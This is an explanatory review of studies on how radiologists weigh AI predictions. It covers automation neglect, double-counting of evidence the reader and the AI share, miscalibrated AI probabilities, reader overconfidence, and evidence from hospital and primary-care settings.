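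The direction of the AI's mistakes also mattered. Readers' error increased by 2.9 points when the AI's prediction was 20 to 40 points too high, but fell by 2.7 points when it was too low by the same amount. Predictions that were too low may have helped by lowering readers' own estimates, which seem to have been too high. On the two main findings, those estimates averaged 23%, while the panel found disease in 14.7% of cases. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how readers think from these patterns, because the AI's errors also vary with the kind of patient.

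Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the reader's unaided estimate, using the two designs in which a reader judged the same case with and without the AI. The AI helped when readers had been unsure and did harm when they had been confident that disease was absent. Using the same unaided estimate to group the cases and as the baseline for comparison limits this evidence.

Suppose a reader looking at a healthy patient's X-ray is equally likely to report 5% or 25%, depending on the day. If we select the occasions when they reported 5%, their second estimate will average 15%, and their error will seem to have grown. If we select the occasions when they reported 25%, their error will seem to have shrunk. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce losses among confident readers and gains among less confident ones even if the second reading were also unaided. The results by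 AI prediction don't have this problem, because the prediction for a given X-ray is always the same.

Yu and colleagues show how misleading this effect can be. They asked whether readers who made larger errors without the AI gained more from it. When they measured unaided error and gain on the same cases, each additional point of error appeared to add 0.36 points to the gain. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

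Readers differed in how much they gained. On the two main findings, 48% of readers improved with the AI. Among the 140 readers in the study by Yu and colleagues, the average effect across all findings ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, which is substantial given that unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, chest specialisation and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain.

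Martin found two traits that did predict how much readers gained, also using separate cases. Among readers whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate ones gained more. Among equally accurate readers, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. A one-standard-deviation difference in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain in yes-or-no accuracy. Neither trait is a statistically significant predictor by itself, and Martin did not preregister the analysis, so the finding needs confirming with other readers.

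### Why the losses count against correct updating

A radiologist who uses information correctly can't expect to do worse for having it, and this also holds within any group of cases the radiologist can identify from what they know. Radiologists can see the AI's prediction, so they can tell when it is between 20% and 60%. The radiologists did worse with the predictions in that range, so either they combined the evidence wrongly or they had false beliefs about what the predictions meant.

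Yu and colleagues report results by size of AI error. These show when assistance did harm, but they don't show that readers made a mistake in using it. A reader can't tell in advance which predictions are wrong, and even someone who reasons perfectly will sometimes reach a wrong answer from good evidence.

The argument about uncertain predictions also has a gap, because the guarantee doesn't hold for the team's measure of error. Suppose a reader's unaided estimate is 10% for each of 100 patients, 40 of whom are ill, and the AI's prediction correctly raises that estimate to 40%. The average gap between the report and the answer (1 if ill, 0 if not) is 0.48 if the reader reports 40% and 0.42 if they stick to 10%, so the reader who updated correctly appears to do worse. With squared error, the correct report does better, scoring 0.24 against 0.33.

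Counting wrong follow-up decisions doesn't solve the problem, because the right choice can produce more of them. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% probability of disease, and a radiologist considers a missed case twice as bad as a needless follow-up. The radiologist should follow up all 100, because about 60 needless follow-ups are less bad than about 40 missed cases.

Agarwal and colleagues fill this gap by estimating from the experiment's data what a reader who combined both sources correctly would have reported. They found that the AI's help would have reduced this reader's error, even on the team's own measure. They also found that when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, this reader would have lowered their estimate on average, whereas the radiologists raised theirs. This difference in direction is stronger evidence than the losses themselves. Someone who only underweights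 the AI still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so underweighting alone can't explain a move in the wrong direction.

### Whether the displayed probabilities were too high

Although only 14.7% of cases are positive, a prediction of 40% could be a reason to lower an estimate if the AI's probabilities were too high, so that disease was present in far fewer than 40 of every 100 cases given that prediction. The team converted the readers' probabilities into actual frequencies to check the results, but during the experiment they displayed the AI's probabilities exactly as the model produced them.

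The published averages suggest that these probabilities were too high. To confirm that the four settings in design 1 contained similar patients, the team reported the average AI prediction in each, which was always between 0.30 and 0.31. The panel found an airspace opacity in about 16% of these cases and a cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%. If the AI had been well calibrated against the panel, its average prediction would have been close to the average of these two figures, but it was about twice as high.

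The team doesn't state which findings the AI's average covers. If it covers all fifteen, it should be compared with a frequency of about 6%, which makes the discrepancy larger. The discrepancy is smaller but remains under a more lenient standard, which counts a finding as present whenever the panel's average is above 30%. About 21% of the judgments on the two main findings are then positive.

Yu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their averages imply that nearly nine in ten of the AI's errors of 60 to 80 points were overestimates. A well-calibrated AI that mostly gives low probabilities would instead tend to make its large errors by giving low probabilities to patients who turned out to be ill.

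The evidence on whether an X-ray is abnormal at all is harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues report no results for AI predictions below 20% on this question, which suggests that the AI rarely or never gave one that low. The panel judged only 19% of patients abnormal, so by its standard the AI's probabilities were too high here as well. But the radiologists in the experiment judged 51% abnormal, and by their standard the probabilities may not have been too high.

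Researchers can use the dataset that Moehring and colleagues published to check which predictions were too high and by how much, which averages can't show. For example, they can take all the cases with a prediction between 40% and 60% and see whether about half have the finding. High predictions were rare among the 648 judgments (two main findings for each of 324 patients), so the result for them would be imprecise.

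For a rough estimate, suppose the AI overstated the odds of disease by the same factor in every case. That factor would have to be about 2.6 to bring the average prediction from 31% down to the base rate of 14.7%. A displayed 50% would then mean a real probability of about 28%, and a displayed 30% would mean about 14%. A reader who raised their estimate because of a 30% prediction would therefore be making a mistake, since that prediction would be no evidence for disease.

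The readers had little reason to suspect this, since their example X-rays did not include the correct diagnoses. Readers who took the displayed numbers at face value would tend to raise their estimates too much when the AI's prediction was in the middle of the range, where the losses occurred. The AI's ranking against the radiologists is unaffected, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions.

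Inflated probabilities also change what counts as underweighting. In the invented example, the reader who averaged their own 20% with the AI's 50% reported 35%, far below the correct 60%. But if the displayed 50% corresponds to a true probability of 28%, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 instead of 6, and the correct answer is 37%, close to the reader's 35%.

The benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the data uses the panel's answers to work out how much evidence each prediction provides, rather than assuming the displayed probabilities are accurate. The radiologists never saw those answers, so their estimates may differ from the benchmark because they held a false belief about what the displayed percentages meant, even if they combined the two sources sensibly.

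## Estimating the weight radiologists gave the AI

We could easily calculate the weight a reader gave the AI in the invented example because we chose how strong the evidence was. In the experiment, nobody knew how strong each AI prediction was as evidence, so Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate that too.

### The equation and the two errors

The team used an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to describe how people revise probabilities:

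log-odds reported with the AI = b × log-likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × own log-odds

The reader's own log-odds come from the estimate they give without the AI, so they already include the base rate. The weight on the AI's evidence is b, and the weight on the reader's own estimate is d. A reader who combines the two correctly has b = d = 1 and uses the right likelihood ratio.

We can calculate how many times more often ill patients get a given AI prediction than healthy patients do, either across all patients or only among those to whom the radiologist gives the same unaided estimate. The radiologist needs the second ratio because they have already read the image themselves. The two ratios differ if the AI and the radiologist respond to the same marks on the image. A radiologist who uses the first ratio instead commits signal dependence neglect.

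Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d. These definitions compare the two weights with each other, not with 1. A reader with b = d = 0.5 shows neither error, but every estimate they give is too close to 50%. If this reader started from 20% and saw independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, they would report 55% instead of 60%.

### From paired readings to an estimate

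The estimation uses the 5,710 paired readings from designs 2 and 3, which give 11,420 comparisons because each patient has two main findings. Each comparison includes the radiologist's assessment with the AI and their own log-odds without it. The only other quantity needed is the AI's likelihood ratio, which the comparisons don't provide.

Bayes' formula gives the missing ratio by subtraction. The evidence a prediction adds to a reading is the log-odds of disease given both, minus the log-odds given the reading alone. The evidence from the prediction alone is the log-odds given the prediction, minus the log-odds of the base rate. So the team needed to know how often disease is present when, for example, the radiologist estimates a 20% chance of disease and the AI estimates 50%.

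The researchers used gradient-boosted trees because 324 patients were too few to look up those with that combination and count. This method builds hundreds of short decision trees, each a series of questions such as whether the AI's prediction is above 40%, and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. The trees predicted the panel's answer from the reader's unaided estimate, the AI's prediction and the reader's identity. The researchers required that a higher estimate from the reader or the AI never lower the result.

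A flexible program can memorise its training cases, so the team split the patients into twenty groups and predicted each group with trees trained on the other nineteen. They used the same split to choose the program's settings, which they acknowledge may have caused mild overfitting. A bigger limitation is that each main finding is present in only about 48 of the 324 patients. Having many readers judge each patient doesn't add patients, so the Bayesian benchmark is a rough estimate.

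The trees also use only what the reader reported, not everything the reader noticed. A reader can give two X-rays the same 20% estimate for different reasons, and the AI's prediction may add new information for one but not the other. The team therefore built another version of the benchmark that also includes the reader's estimates and the AI's predictions for the patient's other findings.

Readers are also inconsistent, so the unaided report is an imperfect guide to what a reader thought when they read the same image with the AI. This makes the assisted report seem only loosely connected to the reader's own opinion, and the estimate of d comes out too low. To correct for this, the team used other readers' reports on the same patient as instruments. An instrument is related to the quantity of interest but not to the error in measuring it. Other readers' reports reflect what the image shows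 but not this reader's momentary slips. The correction matters because, in their 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues found that d was significantly below 1 without it.

Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, so the team raised every probability below 5% to 5% and lowered every one above 95% to 95%. A reader who went from 4% to 1% after seeing the AI's prediction therefore counts as not having changed their estimate. Since most patients don't have the findings, this probably hides some correct downward revisions.

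### The estimates and the choice between models

The team fitted the equation under three assumptions about how readers treat overlap. If an assumption is right, the equation's remaining errors should be unrelated to the instruments. The J-statistic measures how far the errors depart from this condition, so a lower value indicates a better fit.

| Assumption about the reader | b | d | J-statistic |
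|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for overlap, using all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The independence model fits far better than either overlap model, with a probability below 0.1% that chance explains the difference. In that model, evidence that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only 1.6. The overlap models also put much less weight on the AI than on the reader's own estimate, so the finding of automation neglect doesn't depend on which model fits best.

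However, the test compares only readers who ignore the overlap completely with readers who allow for it completely. A radiologist in between might give the AI's opinion about a quarter of its full weight because it is based on the same image they saw. Their reports would fit the independence model with b near 0.26, even though they hadn't forgotten the overlap. Part of the estimated neglect of the AI could therefore be a rough correction for overlap. It would still be a poor correction, because the right discount differs from patient to patient.

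### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone is harmless for every combination of reading and prediction, not just on average. They assume that d = 1 and that the reader uses the right likelihood ratio.

The reader recommends follow-up when their log-odds of disease exceed some threshold. The AI's prediction should shift those log-odds by a certain amount. With b between 0 and 1, the reader shifts them in the right direction, but by only part of that amount. If the partial shift crosses the threshold, the full shift would too. So whenever the AI changes this reader's decision, the new decision is the one a perfect reasoner would make. Otherwise, the reader does exactly as well as before.

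With the earlier threshold of one third, the reader who should move from 20% to 60% reaches only 30% when b = 0.3, so the AI doesn't change their recommendation. With b = 0.5, they reach 38% and correctly recommend follow-up. Overweighting, unlike underweighting, can lead to a worse decision than ignoring the AI. If the ratio is only 1.5, the same reader should move to 27%, but with b = 2 they reach 36% and order a follow-up that the evidence doesn't support.

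Some other error must therefore cause any losses, and ignoring overlap is enough to cause them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any positive values of b and d, a reader who ignores overlap will do worse with the AI in some cases. For example, a prediction may look strong taken alone but add almost nothing to what the reader has already seen. It will move a reader who is just below the threshold above it, although a perfect reasoner would stay below. A smaller b makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The proof doesn't show that the losses outweigh the gains across all patients.

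The other possible source of losses is d. If it isn't 1, seeing the AI changes how much readers trust their own reading, and the guarantee fails for any threshold other than 50%. The estimate is 0.88 with a standard error of 0.01, so it differs from 1 by much more than chance would explain. The team regards it as close enough to 1 for the theory to apply. But with d = 0.88, merely seeing a prediction that contains no information (a ratio of 1) would move a reader from 10% to 12.6%.

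### Two invented cases

With b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, the two errors sometimes cancel out. This can happen when a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20% and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6 on its own, but only 2 given what the radiologist has already seen.

- The AI's evidence contributes 0.26 × 1.79 = 0.47.
- The radiologist's own estimate contributes 0.88 × −1.39 = −1.22.
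- The sum is −0.75, which is a probability of 32%.

Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 2 gives the correct answer, 1 to 2, or 33%. The radiologist greatly overestimates the strength of the AI's evidence but uses only a quarter of it, and so ends up almost exactly right. If a training course persuaded this radiologist to use full weights but not to allow for overlap, they would report 60%.

In the other case, the radiologist estimates a 10% probability of disease and the AI predicts 30%. With a base rate of 15%, a well-calibrated prediction of 30% has a likelihood ratio of 2.43 on its own. Given the radiologist's reading, however, the ratio is 0.7, so the prediction is evidence against disease.

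An AI prediction of 30% can be evidence of illness among all patients but evidence against it among those to whom a radiologist gave 10%. Most healthy patients have clear images, for which the AI gives predictions near zero, so among all patients a 30% is suspicious. But the radiologist would have given a clear image 1% or 2%. Their 10% means that they have noticed a faint mark, and the AI often gives 30% to healthy patients with such marks. Suppose 1,000 patients get 10% from this radiologist and 100 of them are ill. The AI gives 30% to 360 of the 900 healthy patients, but to only 28 of the 100 ill ones, because most of the ill ones get a higher prediction. Of the 388 patients who get 10% from the radiologist and 30% from the AI, 28 are ill, or 7%.

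The radiologist should therefore go down from 10% to 7%, but the equation gives 0.26 × 0.89 − 0.88 × 2.20 = −1.70, which corresponds to 15%. As long as the radiologist uses the ratio taken alone, no weight on the AI's evidence could correct this, since a larger b would raise the report further. The value of d and the AI's evidence contribute about equally to the rise, and either one without the other would take the radiologist from 10% to between 12% and 13%.

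### Three groups of cases

Agarwal and colleagues also used the two ratios to test the model. For every unaided report, they compared the ratio taken alone with the ratio given the reading, and sorted the reports into three groups. If readers ignore overlap, the AI should help when both ratios point the same way and the one taken alone is no stronger, because readers can't then overshoot. It should do harm when the ratios point in opposite directions, as they do for the radiologist who said 10%. When both point the same way but the ratio taken alone is stronger, the AI could either help or do harm.

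The table shows the change in average error when readers saw the AI, where a minus sign means an improvement. The last row weights each group by its share of cases.

| Ratio taken alone, compared with ratio given the reading | Share of cases | Observed | Independence model | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.208 |
| Same direction, stronger | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.010 |
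| Opposite directions | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.085 |
| All cases | 100% | +0.002 | +0.001 | −0.077 |

A large improvement in a quarter of the cases and smaller losses in the rest nearly cancel out, which matches the experiment's average result. The directions of these changes are also consistent with the theory. A model in which readers allow for overlap and only underweight the AI predicts improvements in all three groups, so it can't explain the losses.

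The sizes agree less well. The observed improvement in the first row is five times what the independence model predicts. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the gap, because the team again used the reader's unaided report both to sort the cases and as the baseline.

Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, and the independence model also does best with this sorting. For predictions between 20% and 60%, it reproduces both the rise in readers' estimates and the loss of accuracy. A reader who only underweights the AI would have lowered their estimates in that range, as the perfect reasoner would.

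### When the readers' own probabilities are too high

The method estimates what the AI adds to a reading by subtracting the log-odds the reader reported without AI help. It doesn't correct those unaided reports, which were too high on average, at 23% against a base rate of 14.7%.

If a reader says 23% for a group of patients of whom 15% are ill, and the AI's predictions add nothing to that reading, the best estimate given both sources is 15%. Subtracting the reader's stated log-odds from the log-odds of that estimate then makes the AI's predictions look like evidence against disease, with a ratio of about 0.6, but the ratio only reflects the correction of the reader's overestimate. Some of the cases in which the two ratios point in opposite directions may have arisen this way rather than because the reader and the AI shared evidence.

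The same applies to the perfect reasoner's improvement of 0.077, about a third of the readers' average error with only the X-ray. When the team converted the readers' probabilities into actual frequencies of disease, without using the AI, that error fell from 0.226 to 0.187. Correcting the readers' probabilities alone might therefore provide roughly half of the apparent benefit of combining the two sources correctly.

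The team repeated the estimation using converted reports as the readers' own estimates. The independence model still fitted best, with a J-statistic of 93 against 420 and 551 for the overlap models, although all three fitted much worse than before. In the independence model, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, each with a standard error of 0.02, so the gap between them shrank from 0.62 to 0.04. In the overlap model that uses all findings, b was 1.10 and d was 0.89, which would be automation bias.

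Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as robust to this change. That is fair for the finding that readers ignored overlap, but much less so for the finding that they underweighted the AI, which nearly disappears. However, the converted reports aren't clearly better than the originals. Each reader in these two designs saw only 50 or 60 patients, of whom about eight had a given finding, so any conversion fitted to individual readers is imprecise. It is also unclear which estimate radiologists start from when deciding how far to move. It may be the 23% they stated, even if that should have been 15%.

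### Other checks on the estimates

The team published a plan for the experiment in advance, but it did not cover this estimation or the test between models. They could therefore choose the candidate models and the instruments after seeing the data, which is a reason to check how well the results hold under other choices.

The independence model does well by this standard, and it fits best in each of three further analyses. An alternative statistical method that doesn't require deciding how much each instrument counts gives the same weights, 0.26 and 0.88. Pooling ten findings for which the AI makes predictions gives 0.26 and 1.07. The weights for whether the X-ray is abnormal at all are 0.24 and 0.89.

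The overlap model's estimate of b is much less stable. With all findings included, the estimate is 0.53 with the main method, −0.01 with the alternative method and 1.10 with converted reports. If radiologists do allow for overlap, we can therefore learn little from this experiment about how much weight they give the AI.

The team also added squared terms to the equation so that the weights could vary with the strength of the evidence, but this hardly changed the point at which readers would recommend follow-up. Readers lowered their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was below 20%. They would not have done so if they simply reported the higher of their own estimate and the AI's, as they might if they feared being blamed for a missed disease.

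In the 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues estimated separate weights for each reader and found that most values of b were between 0.1 and 0.4. The average therefore reflects how most readers behaved, rather than a mix of some who ignored the AI and others who deferred to it. But most of the paired readings came from VinMec, so the spread among radiologists in general could be wider.

### How the estimates changed between versions

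The conclusion that readers both underweight the AI and ignore overlap has not changed since the first version, but the numbers and methods behind it have.

| Version | Independence model | Overlap model, all findings | Method for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | b = 0.29, d = 1.10, constant = 0.40 | b = 0.35, d = 1.05, constant = 0.37 | Random forest |
| November 2025 | b = 0.26, d = 0.87 | b = 0.49, d = 1.02 | Random forest |
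| August 2026 | b = 0.26, d = 0.88 | b = 0.53, d = 1.02 | Gradient-boosted trees |

A random forest also combines many decision trees, but it builds them separately and averages their predictions. Replacing the random forest made little difference to the main estimates, but had more effect on the question of whether an X-ray is abnormal. On that question, Agarwal and colleagues could not distinguish between the three models in November 2025.

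The evidence for the independence model has become stronger. In 2023, the team tested different models against different numbers of conditions and used a criterion that rewarded a model for passing more of them. The independence model did slightly better than an overlap model, scoring −23.96 against −21.12 (lower is better). In later versions, the team tested all the models against the same conditions, and the margin was wide.

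The most informative change is that the later versions have no constant. In 2023, the constant added 0.40 to readers' log-odds whenever the AI was on the screen, whatever it predicted, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. In the later versions, d is also below 1 instead of above it. At the low probabilities typical here, readers in both versions raise their estimates when they see any prediction at all. A reader at 10% who sees a prediction that contains no information would go to 11.7% under the 2023 estimates and to 12.6% under the 2026 estimates.

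This pattern would appear if the displayed probabilities were too high. The AI's average prediction suggests that it overstated the odds of disease by a factor of 2.6. If readers took the numbers at face value and gave them a weight of 0.29, they would add about 0.28 to their log-odds in every case, which is most of the constant. This rough calculation suggests that a value of d below 1 may not mean that readers lost confidence in their own reading.

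### How much overlap it takes to do harm

Agarwal and colleagues prove that ignoring overlap can do harm in some cases, but their proofs don't show how much overlap it takes to make a reader worse off on average. Amin and colleagues answer that question for a simplified setting in which a person and an AI each have some of a common pool of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person tries to estimate the quantity with the least squared error, and knows how reliable the AI is but treats all its clues as new.

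If the overlap is below one half, the AI's help reduces the person's average error no matter how weak the AI is. Above one half, a weak AI increases the error, because counting shared clues twice adds more error than the few new clues remove. The AI then helps only if it is precise enough, and the required precision rises with the overlap.

Suppose that the person's own clues are as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, and that the overlap is two thirds. The AI then helps only if it is at least two thirds as precise as the person's clues. Once it is about 1.1 times as precise, the AI alone does better than the person with its help. The two together are therefore best only within a narrow range of AI precision, and that range disappears when the overlap is above three quarters. Amin and colleagues also argue that a better AI won't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it draws more clues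 from the same source, such as the same X-ray, the share that is new to the person will stay about the same.

The person in this model gives the AI's evidence its full weight, unlike the radiologists. If the person instead gives it a weight of b, the AI helps at any level of precision as long as the overlap is below 1 − b/2. This limit is 50% when b = 1, as before, and 87% when b = 0.26. Underweighting therefore limits the damage from counting the same evidence twice when a reader ignores overlap.

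This makes the radiologists' result harder to explain. In this model, readers who gave the AI so little weight would gain nothing on average only if the overlap between them and the AI were almost complete, and nobody has measured that overlap. The comparison is loose because the radiologists were judging whether a disease was present and the team scored them by a different measure of error. Still, it suggests that ignoring the overlap was not enough to cancel the AI's benefit, and that the radiologists' tendency to raise low estimates whenever they saw a prediction partly explains the result.

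## Separating the possible causes

The estimated weights describe how radiologists used the AI's predictions, but not why. A radiologist who should multiply their odds of disease by 6 but multiplies them by only 1.6 may distrust AI, may trust it but overestimate their own skill, or may not be trying very hard. The reported odds would be the same in each case, so researchers can't identify the cause from the weights alone. They need evidence that they would expect from one cause but not the others, such as a difference between radiologists, a change over time, or a response to something the experiment deliberately varies.

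### Whether readers thought the AI was redundant

Seeing the predictions moved radiologists' estimates about 18% of the way toward the AI's estimates on the two main findings, and about 22% of the way on whether the X-ray was abnormal at all. Their estimates would not have moved if they had assumed that a program looking at the same X-ray had nothing to add to their own reading.

The readers' opinions also support this. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 13% thought the AI was unlikely to be helpful in clinical practice. Agarwal and colleagues also invited comments on the AI and received 104. They used a language model to sort the comments, and it classified 57 as describing the AI as helpful.

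The readers would have been wrong to think the AI redundant, although they and the AI were partly responding to the same things. Among patients with the same panel diagnosis, unaided readers gave higher estimates when the AI's prediction was higher. The readers also had information that the AI lacked, since among patients with similar AI predictions, their unaided estimates were higher for those the panel considered ill.

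In the model that fits best, readers make the opposite mistake and count overlapping evidence as new. In the earlier example, where the reader starts at 20% and the correct answer is 33%, someone who thinks the AI is redundant stays at 20%, while someone who ignores the overlap and gives the prediction full weight goes to 60%. These errors need opposite corrections, because the first reader has to learn that the prediction reflects evidence they missed, and the second that it mostly reflects evidence they have already considered.

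It is harder to dismiss a weaker version of the redundancy explanation, in which radiologists give the AI's predictions little weight as a rough allowance for overlap between its evidence and their own. The chest X-ray experiment can't test this because nobody told the radiologists how much the evidence overlapped.

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish primary care doctors estimated the probability that hypothetical patients had a bacterial urinary tract infection. In one part, the doctors saw an AI's prediction and the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test. They were told either that the prediction was independent of the dipstick result or that it already took the result into account, in which case the dipstick added no information.

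The doctors revised their estimates almost as much when the dipstick was redundant, even though the team had told them it was. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a positive AI prediction and a positive dipstick than after an equally informative AI prediction alone. Since these doctors barely allowed for complete overlap when told about it, it seems unlikely that radiologists cut the AI's weight by three quarters to allow for an overlap nobody had mentioned.

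### Overconfidence

Radiologists who overrate their own readings might see little reason to change them. There is good evidence that medical staff can be far too confident about difficult images. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in *Radiology* led by Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and the Rambam medical centre and Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion. In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, decided whether each of 48 bone X-rays showed a tumour or was normal. On the difficult X-rays they were right only about 37% of the time, but their average confidence was about 80%.

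Guessing would be right about half the time, so these images were an extreme test that misled people rather than just leaving them unsure. Choosing difficult cases can also make people look more overconfident than they are. Someone who is right in 80% of the cases where they feel 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, but on the X-rays that most people got wrong, their accuracy will be low while their confidence stays at about 80%. The study also measured people's confidence in their own readings, not their response to an AI.

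A reader can be badly overconfident in their own judgment and still give the AI full weight. Suppose a reader reports 5% when the evidence supports 20%, and the AI then supplies independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. If the reader multiplies their odds by 6, they reach 24% instead of 60%, and the error comes entirely from their initial estimate. Overconfidence can explain a weight of 0.26 only if it also makes readers discount evidence from other sources.

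The chest X-ray data don't show general overconfidence either. On average, readers overestimated the probability of the two main findings. If a reader gives each patient in a group a 23% chance of being ill and 15% of them are ill, the reader is underconfident, because they are 77% confident that each patient is healthy and would be right 85% of the time. Correcting the readers' probabilities nearly removed the gap between the two estimated weights, so some of the apparent neglect of the AI may come from poor calibration in the readers' initial estimates.

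Comparing readers tests overconfidence more directly. If overconfidence causes the underweighting, the most overconfident readers should gain least from the AI. Martin found that, among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. Confidence here means the probability a reader gives to the answer they lean towards, so a reader who gives a finding a 10% probability is 90% confident that it is absent.

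The same pattern appears among the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI, which makes the comparison cleaner. Across their 3,730 reader-patient pairs, radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.52 percentage points more in yes-or-no accuracy from the AI than others who were equally accurate. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.57 points more than others who were equally well calibrated.

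This fits the overconfidence explanation, but the support is weak. Martin's main measure of calibration ignores the direction of the gap, so it treats underconfident and overconfident readers alike. When he kept the direction, readers who were one standard deviation more overconfident gained 0.34 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 points less to 0.09 points more. The overconfidence explanation predicts a smaller gain for these readers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

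The comparison also depends on holding accuracy fixed. Without that adjustment, calibration had no relationship with the gain (−0.009 points, p = 0.96), probably because accurate readers also tended to be well calibrated and had fewer mistakes left to correct, so the two relationships cancelled out. A gain in accuracy also doesn't measure how much weight readers gave the AI. Well-calibrated readers may benefit because they know when to rely on the AI, even if they don't rely on it more.

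### Small revisions and slow learning

People sometimes explain the result by saying that radiologists update slowly. If this means that they revise each estimate too little, such as going from 20% to 30% when they should go to 60%, it only restates the finding that they give the AI too little weight. But it could also mean that radiologists need many cases to learn how good an AI is. That would explain the finding, and it predicts that the AI's influence grows as they gain experience with it.

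The 33 VinMec radiologists provide a test, because each made 30 readings with the AI in each of four sessions. The table shows how much seeing the predictions changed the distance between readers' estimates and the AI's, and readers' error, on a scale from 0 to 1. A more negative number in the middle column means the AI had more influence.

| Session | Change in distance from the AI | Change in error |
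|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.039 | +0.009 |
| 2 | −0.033 | −0.002 |
| 3 | −0.038 | +0.005 |
| 4 | −0.030 | +0.007 |

There is no sign that the AI's influence grew across sessions. The differences between sessions are well within what chance would produce, and the influence was, if anything, smallest in the last session. The readers did get used to the software, since they took about 80 seconds less per patient in the fourth session than in the first.

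However, the published procedure and instructions include no step at which readers learned the correct diagnosis. After 120 readings with the AI, they would know how often it agreed with them but little about how often it was correct. The flat trend therefore rules out the idea that familiarity alone leads readers to give the AI more weight, but it does not show what effect feedback would have.

Previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI predictions. Unfamiliarity with the particular program could still contribute to underweighting, because a radiologist who has learned how far to trust one program still has to learn how far to trust the next.

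### Two years with an AI in a hospital

Radiologists in a hospital have a better chance than those in an experiment of finding out whether they or the AI was right, because patients return, colleagues comment and further tests come back. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies the introduction of AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, at a large academic health system, using data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The AI gives a yes or no instead of a probability. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, displays an orange alert and highlights the suspicious region.

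In their first year with the AI, the hospital's radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings. In the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They disagreed with only 2% to 3% of its negative findings throughout. This is roughly what we would expect if radiologists learn about an AI slowly. If this explanation is right, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, who used an unfamiliar AI for a few dozen cases, behaved like the hospital's radiologists in their first year with the AI.

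But a lower rejection rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because rejecting a false alarm is correct. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a combined estimate from earlier studies, in which programs of this type detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have a clot. Such a program would flag 88 of them, along with 126 of the 900 patients without a clot. A perfect radiologist would reject those 126, which are 59% of the positive findings, and one who rejected only 12% would be treating many patients for clots they didn't have. The hospital's AI may well be more accurate, but nobody can say whether 30% or 12% is closer to the right rate without knowing how many of its positive findings were false.

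The fall could therefore mean that radiologists learned the AI was reliable, or that they gradually stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both possible. Learning may not fully explain the fall, because if the radiologists had all been learning about the same program, their rejection rates should have moved closer together. Yet even after five years of AI use in the health system, some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. Differences between their patients might explain part of this variation.

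Data on how radiologists used the alerts suggest that they disagree with the AI for different reasons. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts, which opens up more detail, agreed with 91% of positive findings. Agreement was 81% both among those who did this for 8% of alerts and among those who did it for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the AI and the 45% group was checking it closely. If so, the rejection rate alone can't be used to tell whether a radiologist neglected the AI's findings or considered them carefully.

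Follow-up scans might show whether the radiologist or the AI was right, but they are hard to interpret. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days, and doctors don't choose those patients at random. Where the radiologist had rejected the AI's positive finding, the same disagreement did not recur on any follow-up scan. That could mean that the radiologist agreed with the AI the second time, or that the AI no longer detected a clot. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, neither found one in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked.

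The second year also differed from the first in other ways. The health system introduced the AI at eight sites over three years, the developer improved how the alerts fitted into the radiologists' software, and the average radiologist went from reading about five of these scans a month to more than ten. The study is the best evidence that radiologists' use of an AI changes over time, but it can't show that their use improves.

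### Distrust of AI as such

A doctor might discount a prediction because it comes from an AI, whatever its accuracy. To test this, researchers need to present the same evidence with and without the AI label. The chest X-ray experiment did not make this comparison, which was the main purpose of the Danish experiment.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, each doctor read descriptions of six hypothetical patients and estimated the probability of infection from the symptoms. Doctors then saw either dipstick results or predictions from an AI that used patient data, depending on the group to which they had been randomly assigned. The researchers gave both the same accuracy and told the doctors what it was. Doctors who saw the AI's predictions revised their estimates 41% less than those who saw dipstick results. Because the evidence was equally strong, its source must account for the difference.

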